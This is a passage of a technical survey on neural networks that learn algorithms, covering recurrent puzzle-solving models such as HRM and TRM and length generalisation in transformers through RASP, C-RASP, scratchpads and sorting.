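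The method needs a lot of supervision. According to Mohsenvand, it learns its states from the hints at every step, receives the true states during training and runs for the true number of steps. Without hints, it got only 79% of nodes right in breadth-first search on 64-node graphs.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the idea to insertion sort. They arranged the items in a chain and gave each position one of six states, such as "the item being inserted" or "the item to its left". The network received the result of every comparison between neighbours, so it didn't have to learn to compare numbers, only when to swap two values and how the states move along the chain. To sort 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, for example, it swaps the 3 with the 6 and then with the 4, stops because 2 is smaller than 3, and moves on to the 7.

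After training on lists of 16 items, the network sorted every test list of 64 and 128 items. But it needed an additional training signal that indicated at each step whether the current item had reached its place. Without that signal, it sorted no lists, even at length 16. It still had the discrete states, the comparisons and the correct values at every step, but it didn't learn to use them to sort.

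Mohsenvand's network with yes-or-no values shows that discrete states don't always require hints. It makes hard decisions when it computes an answer, but training uses the slope of a smooth function instead, so gradient descent still works. In one test of Bellman–Ford, the farthest of 250 towns was 63 roads from the source, while routes in the training graphs had at most 15. All three trained discrete networks found the right previous town for all 250. Three networks that carried ordinary numbers from step to step did so for 58, 27 and 137 towns. However, the discrete networks calculated route lengths by a built-in rule, so Mohsenvand reports such tasks separately.

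### Passing the skill to language models

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) turns the traces of all 30 algorithms into text, so that researchers can train language models on them and test the models on other inputs. The model has to carry out each algorithm by itself, one token at a time.

Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and connects it to a small, separate reasoning network. Mohsenvand tested this on contexts that state who is whose parent, followed by a question such as whether one person is another's ancestor. A language model with 7 billion parameters read each sentence separately, and the reasoning network chained the facts together. The reasoning network was trained on yes-or-no answers to questions about contexts of at most 16 statements. It then answered every test question correctly with 1,000 statements, while the language model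 alone got 44% right. Mohsenvand proved that all 23 trained networks that had learned the task are correct for any number of statements, provided that the language model reads each sentence correctly and nobody is their own ancestor.

Real text is harder. On CLUTRR, a set of family stories written by people, the combination raised the language model's score from 33.3% to 64.6%, but the best large reasoning model scored 73.2% without such an addition.

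### Why not just run the algorithm?

Veličković's essay in The Gradient quotes a reviewer who wrote of one of his papers, "I am just not sure that this research should even exist." He accepts the main point, that the original algorithm will always do its own job at least as well as a network trained to imitate it. The algorithm also needs far less computation. On a graph with 64 nodes, a simple version of Dijkstra's algorithm examines at most 64² = 4,096 connections, whereas a single FloydNet layer combines 64³ = 262,144 pairs of states, each with hundreds of numbers, and the network has up to 80 layers. The objection is stronger now that language models can write and run the algorithm. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT solved the benchmark's tasks this way, in Python.

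Veličković gives three kinds of cases in which running the algorithm is impossible or not enough. In a pure mathematics project, the known algorithm needed information that the researchers didn't have, but a network with the same structure helped them find a pattern. In computer networking, the exact method for configuring routers was very slow. A trained network was up to 490 times faster and met more than 90% of the requirements on average, so it is useful if an engineer checks the result.

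The third case is the most general. A route planner needs a travel time for every road, but real traffic data doesn't come in that form. One could train a network to predict the travel times and then run Dijkstra's algorithm on them, but the algorithm has no way to correct for wrong predictions. Veličković proposes replacing the algorithm with a trained processor that receives much richer information about each road. This gives up the guarantee of a correct answer, and the failures in breadth-first search show how a processor can break down when its inputs fall outside the range it was trained on. Petersen's differentiable algorithms keep the exact procedure and train only the network that supplies its input, so a learned processor is the better choice only if the richer information helps more than the loss of exactness hurts.

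Imitation may also be useful where no fast exact algorithm exists. Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet on travelling salesman problems with arbitrary distances and up to 100 cities. On problems with 101 to 200 cities, it found the best tour 99.8% of the time with ten attempts, compared with 38.8% for a standard approximate program. But the training examples came from Concorde, a conventional exact solver, which took more than a million hours of processor time to produce them.

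## Networks that repeat one block for longer on harder puzzles

A network with 80 separate layers performs 80 layers of computation on every input, whether the maze is small or huge. A network that repeats one block of layers, with the same weights each time, can run for longer on harder inputs. It might run the block 30 times during training and 2,000 times on a larger maze afterwards. The Neural GPU worked this way in 2015, but the length of the input fixed its number of steps. Later designs leave that number free, and researchers have tried them mainly on puzzles. The question for each design is whether the network learned a procedure that works on puzzles of any size or only learned to solve one size well.

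The answer to a puzzle x after m steps is

f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x))),

where p turns the puzzle into an initial state, r is the repeated block and h reads an answer from the final state.

### More steps than in training

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained such networks on easy problems and tested them on harder ones, a method they call deep thinking. The block's four layers were all convolutional, so it could run on inputs of any size. The training data contained only problems and correct answers.

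The simplest task was prefix sums, in which each output bit shows whether the number of 1s so far is odd. For example, the input 100101 gives 111001. The networks trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits, using about ten steps. They solved 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings with the same number of steps, and over 90% with more steps. Networks with separate weights in each layer solved at most 53%, even with hundreds of layers.

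The maze networks trained on 9×9 mazes and were tested on 13×13 ones. Networks trained with 20 steps solved about half of the larger mazes in 20 steps and over 70% in 25. The chess networks trained on 600,000 easy puzzles from the website Lichess and had to find the best move in harder ones. Extra steps also helped, but only modestly. Because a chessboard is always the same size, the chess test varies only difficulty, and Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that a puzzle's rating may be a poor measure of the computation it needs.

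Decoding an answer after every step also showed that the prefix sums came out from left to right, as they would from a simple loop. In one maze, the network had marked two candidate routes by step 4 and had the right path at step 7. By step 9, a few pixels had flipped and the answer was wrong again.

### Why long runs went wrong

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this problem overthinking. The early networks received the puzzle only at the start, so the state had to hold both the puzzle and the partial solution. If the network corrupted its copy of the puzzle, it could not recover it. Training also checked the answer only after a fixed number of steps, so a network could learn behaviour that worked at step 30 but ruined the answer by step 60. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) adds that nothing in the design controls how much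 the state grows or shrinks at each step, which makes training unstable, as repeated multiplication does in a simple recurrent network.

Bansal and colleagues made two changes. The first, recall, gives the block the original puzzle again at every step:

state ← r(state, x).

The second, progressive training, starts from a partial solution. The network runs for a random number of steps n without gradients, then for k more steps with gradients, where n + k is at most 30. The loss is

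L = (1 − α) L(after all 30 steps) + α L(after n + k steps),

and α sets the weight of the progressive part. Because n varies, the network cannot rely on knowing how many steps have passed. It has to learn an update that improves any partial solution.

The networks were trained on 32-bit strings and 9×9 mazes. The table shows their highest average accuracy on much larger problems and the number of steps at which they reached it.

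| Network | 512-bit prefix sums | Steps | 59×59 mazes | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights in each layer | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Repeated block | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| With progressive training | 11.3% | 171 | 0% | – |
| With recall | 96.2% | 466 | 82.7% | 999 |
| With both | 97.1% | 237 | 97.3% | 984 |

Recall made the biggest difference. Progressive training halved the number of steps needed for prefix sums and made the maze networks more accurate. The averages exclude networks that scored below 99% on their training data, including one in five of the maze networks with recall. In chess, where the board stayed the same size, recall and progressive training together raised accuracy only from 78.8% to 82.7%, but they also stopped it from falling in long runs.

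The maze networks could solve much larger puzzles. On 100 mazes of 201×201, they solved 74 in 2,000 steps, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464. They also solved an 801×801 maze in 20,000 steps, the equivalent of about 100,000 layers.

Bansal and colleagues also changed the networks' state while they ran. After 50 steps on a 13×13 maze, they replaced the whole state with zeros, and the networks with recall solved the maze again. When they instead inserted the state from a different maze, these networks still solved the original maze at least 97% of the time. The solution therefore does not depend on one particular sequence of states. Together with the size tests, this is good evidence that the networks learned a procedure that works for many sizes.

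Repeating the block for longer may work for only one kind of maze. The program that generated the mazes carves passages by depth-first search, which leaves exactly one route between any two cells. A network can find that route by filling in dead ends, without comparing route lengths. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) varied the test mazes in ways other than size, and the networks failed on several of these variations. Training on more diverse mazes fixed some of the failures but did not improve performance on harder mazes.

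### Two small networks for hard puzzles

Repeated blocks attracted much wider attention in 2025 with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took the idea of a fast and a slow module from the brain. Each module is a four-layer transformer with its own state, and together they have 27 million parameters. The fast module updates its state at every step,

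z_fast ← f_fast(z_fast, z_slow, x),

and after every second step the slow module updates its own:

z_slow ← f_slow(z_slow, z_fast).

One pass consists of four fast and two slow updates, after which the network reads an answer from the slow state. The trainer then computes the loss, adjusts the weights and starts another pass on the same puzzle from the state where the last one ended. This method, called deep supervision, allows up to 16 passes, or 384 layers of computation. As in progressive training, the network learns to improve on a state left by earlier steps. Gradients do not flow back from one pass to the previous one, which saves much memory. The network also learns, through an extra output, when to stop so that training can move on to another puzzle. In tests, it runs all 16 passes.

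Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this design. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has a single two-layer network and keeps a current answer y and working notes z. It updates the notes six times and then the answer once:

z ← net(x, y, z), six times, then y ← net(y, z).

Each pass repeats this cycle three times, and gradients flow through all of the last cycle. In HRM, they flow only through the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues justified that shortcut with a theorem that assumes the states have stopped changing, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that HRM's states were still changing when the shortcut was applied.

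The Sudoku test used Sudoku-Extreme, a set of puzzles on which a good solver program has to guess and backtrack 22 times on average. The mazes were 30×30, and their shortest paths were more than 110 steps long.

| System | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
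| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 or 19 million | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

Each task had only about 1,000 original training examples, but the trainers usually added altered versions of them. For Sudoku, they made 1,000 versions of each puzzle by swapping digits, rows and columns, so the networks trained on about a million grids. They also made up to 1,000 versions of each ARC task. TRM trained on eight versions of each maze, while HRM trained only on the original mazes.

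TRM did better with smaller networks. Its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 79.5% with four layers instead of two, and to 82.4% with separate networks for the notes and the answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit such small training sets, but has no theory to explain it. The largest drop, to 56.5%, came from truncating backpropagation as HRM does.

The order of the updates seems to matter less. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) describes a network that passes a single state through two layers in random order. It scored 87.2% on Sudoku, almost the same as TRM. But without deep supervision, it memorised the training puzzles and did poorly on new ones.

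TRM's best Sudoku score comes from the version without attention. That version has a separate weight for every pair of positions in the grid, so it can only process grids of 81 cells.

### What produced the ARC scores

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2 in an independent test on hidden tasks. ARC Prize called the ARC-AGI-1 score impressive for such a small network, then changed one part of the system at a time to see what produced it.

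HRM's hierarchy contributed little. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained with the same repeated passes, came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's score. The number of passes mattered far more. Going from one to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. The extra passes helped mainly by improving training, and less by letting the network compute for longer on a hard task during the test. When both were limited to one pass in the test, a network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one.

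ARC Prize also found that HRM learns each task's rule during training, rather than working it out from examples at test time. Its input is a grid and an identification number for the task, without the task's examples, so it has to learn what transformation each number stands for. A task with a new number requires new training, so the training set includes the examples from the test tasks, though not the answers to be predicted. When ARC Prize removed all other tasks from training, the score on the public test set fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of HRM's performance thus came from training on each task's own examples, which ARC Prize compares to using gradient descent to store a program in the weights.

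TRM has the same limitation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that giving TRM a blank or random identification number reduced its score to zero. TRM also reached most of its final accuracy at the first step, and voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle accounted for nearly 11 points. The scores are still valid, since the rules allow training on the examples, but they are weak evidence that a small network can infer an unfamiliar rule by computing for longer. Large language models have since scored much higher on these puzzles. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 75.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, above all the small recursive networks.

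### Sudoku without the rules of Sudoku

Longer runs help with Sudoku. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) retrained HRM and the attention version of TRM and measured how many 9×9 puzzles each network solved with different numbers of passes. Their own network is called SE-RRM.

| Passes in the test | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
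| HRM | 2% | 49% | 64% | 67% | 68% |
| TRM | 3% | 55% | 72% | 78% | 80% |
| SE-RRM | 16% | 77% | 94% | 98% | 99% |

All three kept improving beyond 16 passes. But improving with more passes does not show that a network applies the puzzle's rules. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail on a puzzle with only one empty cell. On harder puzzles, its answer became correct suddenly, at one critical step, rather than improving steadily. Its state can also settle at several different points, so the network can get stuck. They conclude that HRM seems to guess repeatedly until a guess works.

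Changing the size of the grid is a more direct test. Freinschlag and colleagues trained networks on 9×9 puzzles and tested them on all 288 possible 4×4 grids, which are very easy for people. HRM and TRM solved none. They could not run on 16×16 grids because they represent each symbol with a learned list of numbers, and they had no lists for the symbols 10 to 16.

SE-RRM treats all digits alike. It keeps a state for every combination of a cell and a digit, starts every digit from the same list of numbers, and applies attention first across cells and then across digits. With only 2 million parameters, it solved 95% of the 4×4 puzzles without further training. It solved none of the 216 puzzles at 16×16 or the 42 at 25×25, though it filled 52% and 31% of the empty cells correctly, far more than chance. These tests used 16 passes at every size, and larger grids may well need more.

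### Building the puzzle into the network

*Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) applied TRM's training method to graph neural networks. In its Sudoku network, every cell, row, column and block is a node. Whatever the size of the grid, each cell exchanges messages with three nodes, the ones for its row, column and block, so the network does not have to learn which cells affect each other. With just 16,000 parameters, it solved about 99% of Sudoku-Extreme.

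In this design, a message between two cells must pass through a constraint node, so it takes two steps where a direct connection would take one. If training cuts gradients short, the gradients cover only half as many exchanges between cells, and accuracy falls. Networks trained with gradients that span more steps also benefited more from extra steps in tests.

The tests on larger problems used mazes and two other kinds of problem. A maze network with 32,000 parameters, trained on 30×30 mazes, solved 81% of 90×90 mazes and 47% of 120×120 mazes when it ran for 2,048 passes. It did much worse when its own output determined when to stop. In the N-Queens puzzle, the network must complete a board so that no two queens attack each other. After training on 10×10 boards, the best version solved 63% of 16×16 boards on average. An older graph network with the same wiring and number of parameters, but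 without the new training method, solved 26% at best.

In the hardest test, the network had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula with 200 to 400 variables, after training on formulas with 40 to 200. On one family of formulas it solved 8.0%, compared with 5.2% for NeuroSAT, an earlier graph network with more than six times as many parameters. On another it solved 17.7%, compared with NeuroSAT's 11.3%. With 64 attempts per formula, the scores rose to 26.7% and 44.8%.

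These networks have learned a procedure that works on more than one puzzle size, and their wiring helped more than extra parameters would have. But the procedure is not exact, because accuracy still falls as the puzzles grow. For N-Queens, wrong answers can be filtered out because a finished board is easy to check. When Salvatori and colleagues generated many answers and kept any that passed, one version was nearly perfect on boards up to 20×20.

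The puzzle itself also affects what a network can learn. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained two ordinary transformers on optimal solutions, move by move. Each network predicts the puzzle's next state, which becomes its next input. The networks were trained on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested on sizes 8 to 10. On Block World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, a network with 60 million parameters solved 81% of the larger puzzles, while one with 124 million solved none. The smaller network can compare every part of the current state with the goal, but the larger one's design prevents this. Neither network solved any River Crossing puzzle, even at the training sizes.

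In Block World, a move is legal if the block is on top of its stack, and solutions are short. In River Crossing, each move requires checking a safety rule for everyone involved. Mannem and colleagues also point to accumulated errors. If one move in a thousand goes wrong, a network completes a ten-move solution 99% of the time, but the 1,023 moves of a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi only 36% of the time. However, this cannot be the main reason the networks failed on the Tower of Hanoi, because they failed even with two discs, which requires only three moves. They had only 42 puzzles of that kind for training and validation combined. AlphaNPI, which could call its own programs recursively, learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi.

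## Transformers doing arithmetic and sorting beyond their training length

An ordinary transformer has the same fixed number of layers for every input, unlike a network that repeats one block. Whether it can still learn to add numbers or sort lists longer than those it was trained on depends heavily on how the trainer writes the problem. Since 2023, researchers have also had a way to predict this by checking whether a short program in a very restricted language solves the task.

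### Why short sums do not teach long ones

A transformer generates its answer one token at a time. Each token, a unit of text that is usually a digit in these experiments, requires a full pass through all the layers. Attention lets a token collect information from all earlier tokens at once, but a six-layer transformer has only six rounds of attention per pass, whether the sum has 3 digits or 300. Propagating a carry across 300 columns requires either 300 sequential steps or a parallel method.

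Attention matches keys with queries regardless of token order, so most transformers add a position code to each token, a list of numbers that depends on the token's place in the text. If the network learns these codes and every training sum fits into 40 tokens, the code for position 41 still has its random starting values after training.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, removed this second obstacle by placing each training problem at a random point in a longer text, so that every position code received training. Their transformers still did no better than chance on sums only five tokens longer than those in training. One reason is that the network has to find the right digits to add, and the distance between them depends on the length of the numbers. When two n-digit numbers are separated only by a plus sign, matching digits are n + 1 places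 apart. A network trained on numbers of up to 20 digits has never had to match digits 31 places apart, as 30-digit numbers require.

Making transformers larger does not solve the problem of handling inputs longer than those in training. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cite experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit sums. Training on 30 digits did allow some generalisation to 60.

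### One sum in three formats

To write the answer to 567 + 433 = 1000 in normal order, the model has to start with the 1, which is there only because a carry runs through all three columns. With 432 instead of 433, the answer would be 999. The model therefore has to work out the whole sum before it writes anything.

In reversed order, the model writes 0, 0, 0, 1. The first 0 requires only 7 + 3. For every later column, the model can determine from the digits already written whether a carry comes in. In the middle column, for example, 6 and 3 make 9, but the answer has a 0 there, so that column must have received a carry and passed one on. Each digit takes the same small amount of work, no matter how far the carry travels.

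A scratchpad gives the model space to write intermediate results before its answer:

```
7 + 3 = 10, write 0, carry 1
6 + 3 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1
5 + 4 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1
answer 1000
```

Each line depends on one column and the carry in the line above. The text stores the carry, as the Neural Programmer-Interpreter's scratch pad did. A longer sum automatically gets more passes through the network.

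### Remedies from 2021 to 2025

The results up to 2024 are now dated, but they show which obstacles matter. In *Show Your Work*, Nye and colleagues (2021) trained language models to add numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. The models failed completely on the longer numbers without a scratchpad for intermediate steps, but with one, larger models did better.

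Zhou and colleagues marked each digit with a letter for its place, so that 0567 + 0433 becomes a0 b5 c6 d7 + a0 b4 c3 d3, with the reversed answer d0 c0 b0 a1. The model can then match c6 with c3 by their shared letter instead of counting places. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits then solved 50-digit sums perfectly, even when the carry ran through every column. When the answer was written in normal order, the letters helped only on random sums, which rarely contain long carries. Adding many long carries to the training data made normal order work too, although the same remedy had failed for the Neural GPUs of Price and colleagues.

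In 2024 two groups moved this alignment from the text into the position codes. McLeish and colleagues, in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, gave each digit a code for its place within its own number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their best networks got 99% of 100-digit sums right. Cho and colleagues, in *Position Coupling*, gave the same code to all digits of equal place value and extended addition from 30 digits in training to 200 in testing.

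Both kinds of code are made for arithmetic, but Turing Programs, which Hou and colleagues proposed in 2024, are meant for any algorithm. At each step, the model copies out its working with a small change, as a Turing machine changes one cell of its tape. A model trained on sums of up to 50 digits got 98% of 100-digit sums right. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, point out that Turing Programs do not allow repeated sequences of symbols in the input or the working. This restriction makes copying easier but excludes many computations.

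Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, let a model produce its own training data. In each round, the model answers problems slightly longer than those it has trained on, a filter removes doubtful answers, and the model trains on the rest. This took a model from 10-digit to 100-digit addition, and progress showed no sign of levelling off. This is not length generalisation in the strict sense, because the model eventually trains on 100-digit sums, but it doesn't need anyone to supply the answers to the longer problems.

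### A small language for what transformers compute

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. *Select* compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition. *Aggregate* then averages, for each position, the values at the positions it selected. If the input is 10, 20, 30 and each position selects itself and everything before it, aggregating gives 10, 15, 20. To count how often each letter appears in "hello", each position selects all positions with the same letter, and the numbers selected are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

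In RASP, a select and an aggregate together correspond to one use of attention, and calculations within a single position correspond to the small networks between attention layers. A RASP program therefore shows how many layers a transformer needs for a task. The language has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer can't repeat its layers.

Transformers can implement some RASP programs that are hard for them to learn. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L. Its programs can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but they cannot do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input. A one-line RASP-L program can sort a list by writing, after each number, the smallest number in the list that is larger than it.

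Their conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out any shorter program that works only on the training examples. They compared seven tasks:

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Longest training examples | Result on longer examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | 50 | Almost perfect at 100 |
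| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | 10 | Median of 50% right at 60 |
| Copy symbols that are all different | Yes | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Sort | Yes | 35 | Strong at 50 |
| Copy a text of two repeated symbols | No | Various | Failed |
| Add, in ordinary notation | No | Various | Chance level |
| Parity: is the number of 1s odd or even? | No | Various | Chance level |

The more convincing evidence comes from changing the format of a task. Writing the running parity on a scratchpad makes a short program possible, and most networks trained on more than 35 bits then solved 50-bit problems perfectly. A scratchpad can also lower accuracy, as it did when Zhou and colleagues had networks find the most frequent symbol using steps that seem natural to people but need a longer program.

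Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, doubt that a task is easy to learn just because a short program can solve it. They expect a large transformer with random weights to mix many computations chaotically, at least until training strengthens a useful one. Zhou and colleagues present RASP-L as a tool for prediction and do not claim that the trained weights contain the program.

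### C-RASP: counting and comparing

RASP-L also had no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task lacked a program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced it with an extended form of C-RASP, in which a program counts the earlier positions that meet a condition, adds or subtracts such counts and compares them. Deciding whether a text has more a's than b's is inside C-RASP, since the program is simply

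#a > #b.

Parity is outside. C-RASP can count the a's, but it has no way to divide the count by two and look at the remainder.

C-RASP also can't express n-digit addition or the copying of arbitrary text. To process the second half of an input, a C-RASP program needs only a fixed set of counts from the first half. In a text of a million symbols, each count takes about 20 bits, whereas copying a random string of a million 0s and 1s requires all million bits.

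Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner generalises on every task with a C-RASP program, once its training examples are long enough. The learner perfectly fits all inputs up to half its maximum length and, among the transformers that do so, chooses almost the simplest by a particular measure. Ordinary gradient descent is not guaranteed to do either, and the theorem gives no figure for the training length required.

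Even so, the predictions hold up well in experiments. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on 101 to 150. Of 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks, they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on just those 13. One of the other four tasks only requires finding the most recent non-blank symbol, which recurrent networks learn to do easily. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same split across random seeds, with training lengths up to 200 and test lengths up to 500.

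### How long must the training examples be?

Suppose a learner has to consider only C-RASP programs up to a certain size. There are finitely many of these, so there is some length N such that any two programs that behave differently disagree on at least one input of length N or less. The correct answers for all inputs up to length N are therefore enough to rule out every wrong program. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate N, or even an upper bound on it, from the maximum program size.

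Their proof turns equations into C-RASP programs. To express x × y = z, a program can require a text with n letters x followed by m blocks, each containing one y and n letters z. Such a text has exactly n × m letters z. Combining such checks gives, for any polynomial equation, a program that accepts some text if and only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers. If the length limit were computable, one could search all texts up to that length to find out whether any given equation has a solution. But Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this for all equations.

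The result holds even for two-layer transformers, provided that the precision inside attention grows with input length. If attention rounds to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does, a limit exists, but it grows exponentially with program size. Yang and colleagues show that this exponential growth is unavoidable, using programs such as one that accepts only a string of exactly 1,000,000 a's. Writing that number takes 20 bits, but a learner needs a string of a million letters to distinguish the program from one that accepts nothing.

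These are worst cases, and many tasks need far less. An earlier result for one-layer programs puts the length needed for comparing the number of a's and b's at roughly the square of the largest constant in the program. However, the theory assumes that the learner sees every input up to the limit and fits them all perfectly. Real training uses a small sample, which can only make the task harder.

Bounded parity seemed to contradict the C-RASP theory because C-RASP can express the task, but transformers fail to generalise on it. If a text can contain at most 50 a's, a C-RASP program can check whether their number is even by testing whether the count is 0, 2, 4, and so on up to 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain the failure by the size of this program. For two restricted versions of C-RASP, they proved that the number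 of examples needed grows at most exponentially with program size, whereas the previous upper bound was doubly exponential. Their proof uses the fact that the required texts can be repetitive, such as a million a's followed by a b, so a short description can specify each one.

The program for bounded parity gets longer in proportion to the maximum number of a's, so the upper bound on the number of examples needed grows exponentially with that maximum. Checking whether a text has more than k a's takes a shorter program, whose length is proportional to the number of digits in k, and transformers generalise almost perfectly on this task. The explanation fits both results, but Zetzsche and colleagues proved only how many examples are always enough, not that bounded parity needs that many.

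### What a scratchpad can and cannot add

Without a scratchpad, a transformer can only solve problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. With an unlimited scratchpad and suitable weights, it can simulate any Turing machine and so run any algorithm. Kraus and colleagues asked how much of this power remains if the transformer has to learn from short examples and work correctly on longer ones. They proved that if the scratchpad uses a finite set of symbols and follows a C-RASP program, the problem is still in TC⁰. With standard position codes, the guarantee that an idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs therefore covers no problems outside TC⁰, even with a scratchpad.

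Simulating a Turing machine requires two operations that do not generalise well: copying text with repetitions, and finding the value most recently written to a cell. Kraus and colleagues replace both. They give each cell its own label, called a signpost token, so the model can find it without counting positions. The working also records changes instead of values. Suppose the entries for a cell are 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. Two changes lead to 1 and one leads away from it, so the counts alone show that the cell now holds 1. With both methods, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, and the working grows only in proportion to the machine's running time.

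The proof requires an unlimited supply of signposts, while real models have a fixed vocabulary. But real models can also process only a limited amount of text, and a text of N tokens needs at most N/2 signposts.

Kraus and colleagues then trained transformers with 25 million parameters on problems up to length 30 and tested the models on lengths up to 60. On parity, recording changes gave good results throughout, while ordinary working failed. On the task of tracking how five objects are rearranged, signposts alone extended the range to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding a record of changes improved it further. They report results from the best three seeds, which they selected using a validation set that included longer problems. Comments that list each variable's old and new values also helped pretrained language models trace code.

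### Two ways to sort a list

Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, so the conjecture predicts that transformers can learn to sort lists longer than those they trained on. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found that whether they do depends on the random starting weights. They trained two-layer transformers without position codes to sort 16 different whole numbers, and all the networks they compared learned to do this perfectly. When they switched off the second attention layer, some networks still sorted every list, others sorted none, and hardly any fell in between. The networks that needed the second layer generalised almost perfectly to longer lists, while the ones that didn't need it failed.

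Longer lists contain numbers that are closer together. If a list contains 16 of the numbers from 1 to 256, neighbours in the sorted order are about 15 apart on average. With 128 numbers they are about 2 apart, and with all 256 every gap is 1. A network that sorts with one attention layer spreads its attention over several possible next numbers, and later parts of the network then select one. It fails on lists of consecutive numbers even at the training length, but random tests of 16 numbers almost never include such lists.

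In the networks that use both layers, the first layer handles most of the small gaps and the second handles the large ones. For medium gaps, the first layer seems to give the second an upper limit for the next number, so the second only has to search a narrow range. At typical gaps, the second layer attends mainly to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

Gatmiry and colleagues could choose in advance whether a network sorted with one layer or both by changing the size of its starting weights. When these were the same size in both layers, 26 of 100 networks used both layers to sort. Making the second layer's weights 30% larger raised this to 100, and making the first layer's weights 20% larger reduced it to zero. A wider range of numbers, which makes the task harder, also favours using both layers, while a wider network favours using one.

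When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, however, networks that relied on one layer generalised better than those that used both. The networks that used both went wrong when many numbers were close to the minimum, which also happens more often in longer lists. In each task, how well a method generalised depended on whether the inputs it handled badly became more common with length. Training is therefore not guaranteed to find a short general program even when one exists, and testing at the training length cannot distinguish the two sorting methods.

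### From written steps to direct answers

Writing out every step makes a model slow. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) proposed moving the steps into the network's hidden states, "vertically" through its layers. Deng and colleagues did this in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) by first training a model with all its steps written out, then gradually removing them until the model gave the answer directly. They tested the method on multiplying numbers of up to nine digits.

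Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, studied what such a model learns, using counters that start again from 0 after reaching a fixed number. For example, a counter modulo 7 that starts at 3 and adds 5, 6 and 4 passes through 1 and 0 and ends at 4. The transformers had to give the final state after 15 to 25 inputs. They failed when trained on final answers alone but succeeded when trained to write every state. When the researchers gradually removed the written states, the models in many runs learned to give the answer at once and got more than 95% of new random sequences right.

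Tsilivis and colleagues also tested sequences of the same length whose inputs had unusual totals. Models that wrote every state handled these, but far fewer of the models that answered directly did. In the runs they plotted, accuracy fell as training removed more of the steps. The direct answers seem to come from a shortcut that fits typical sequences, not from a faster version of the original procedure.

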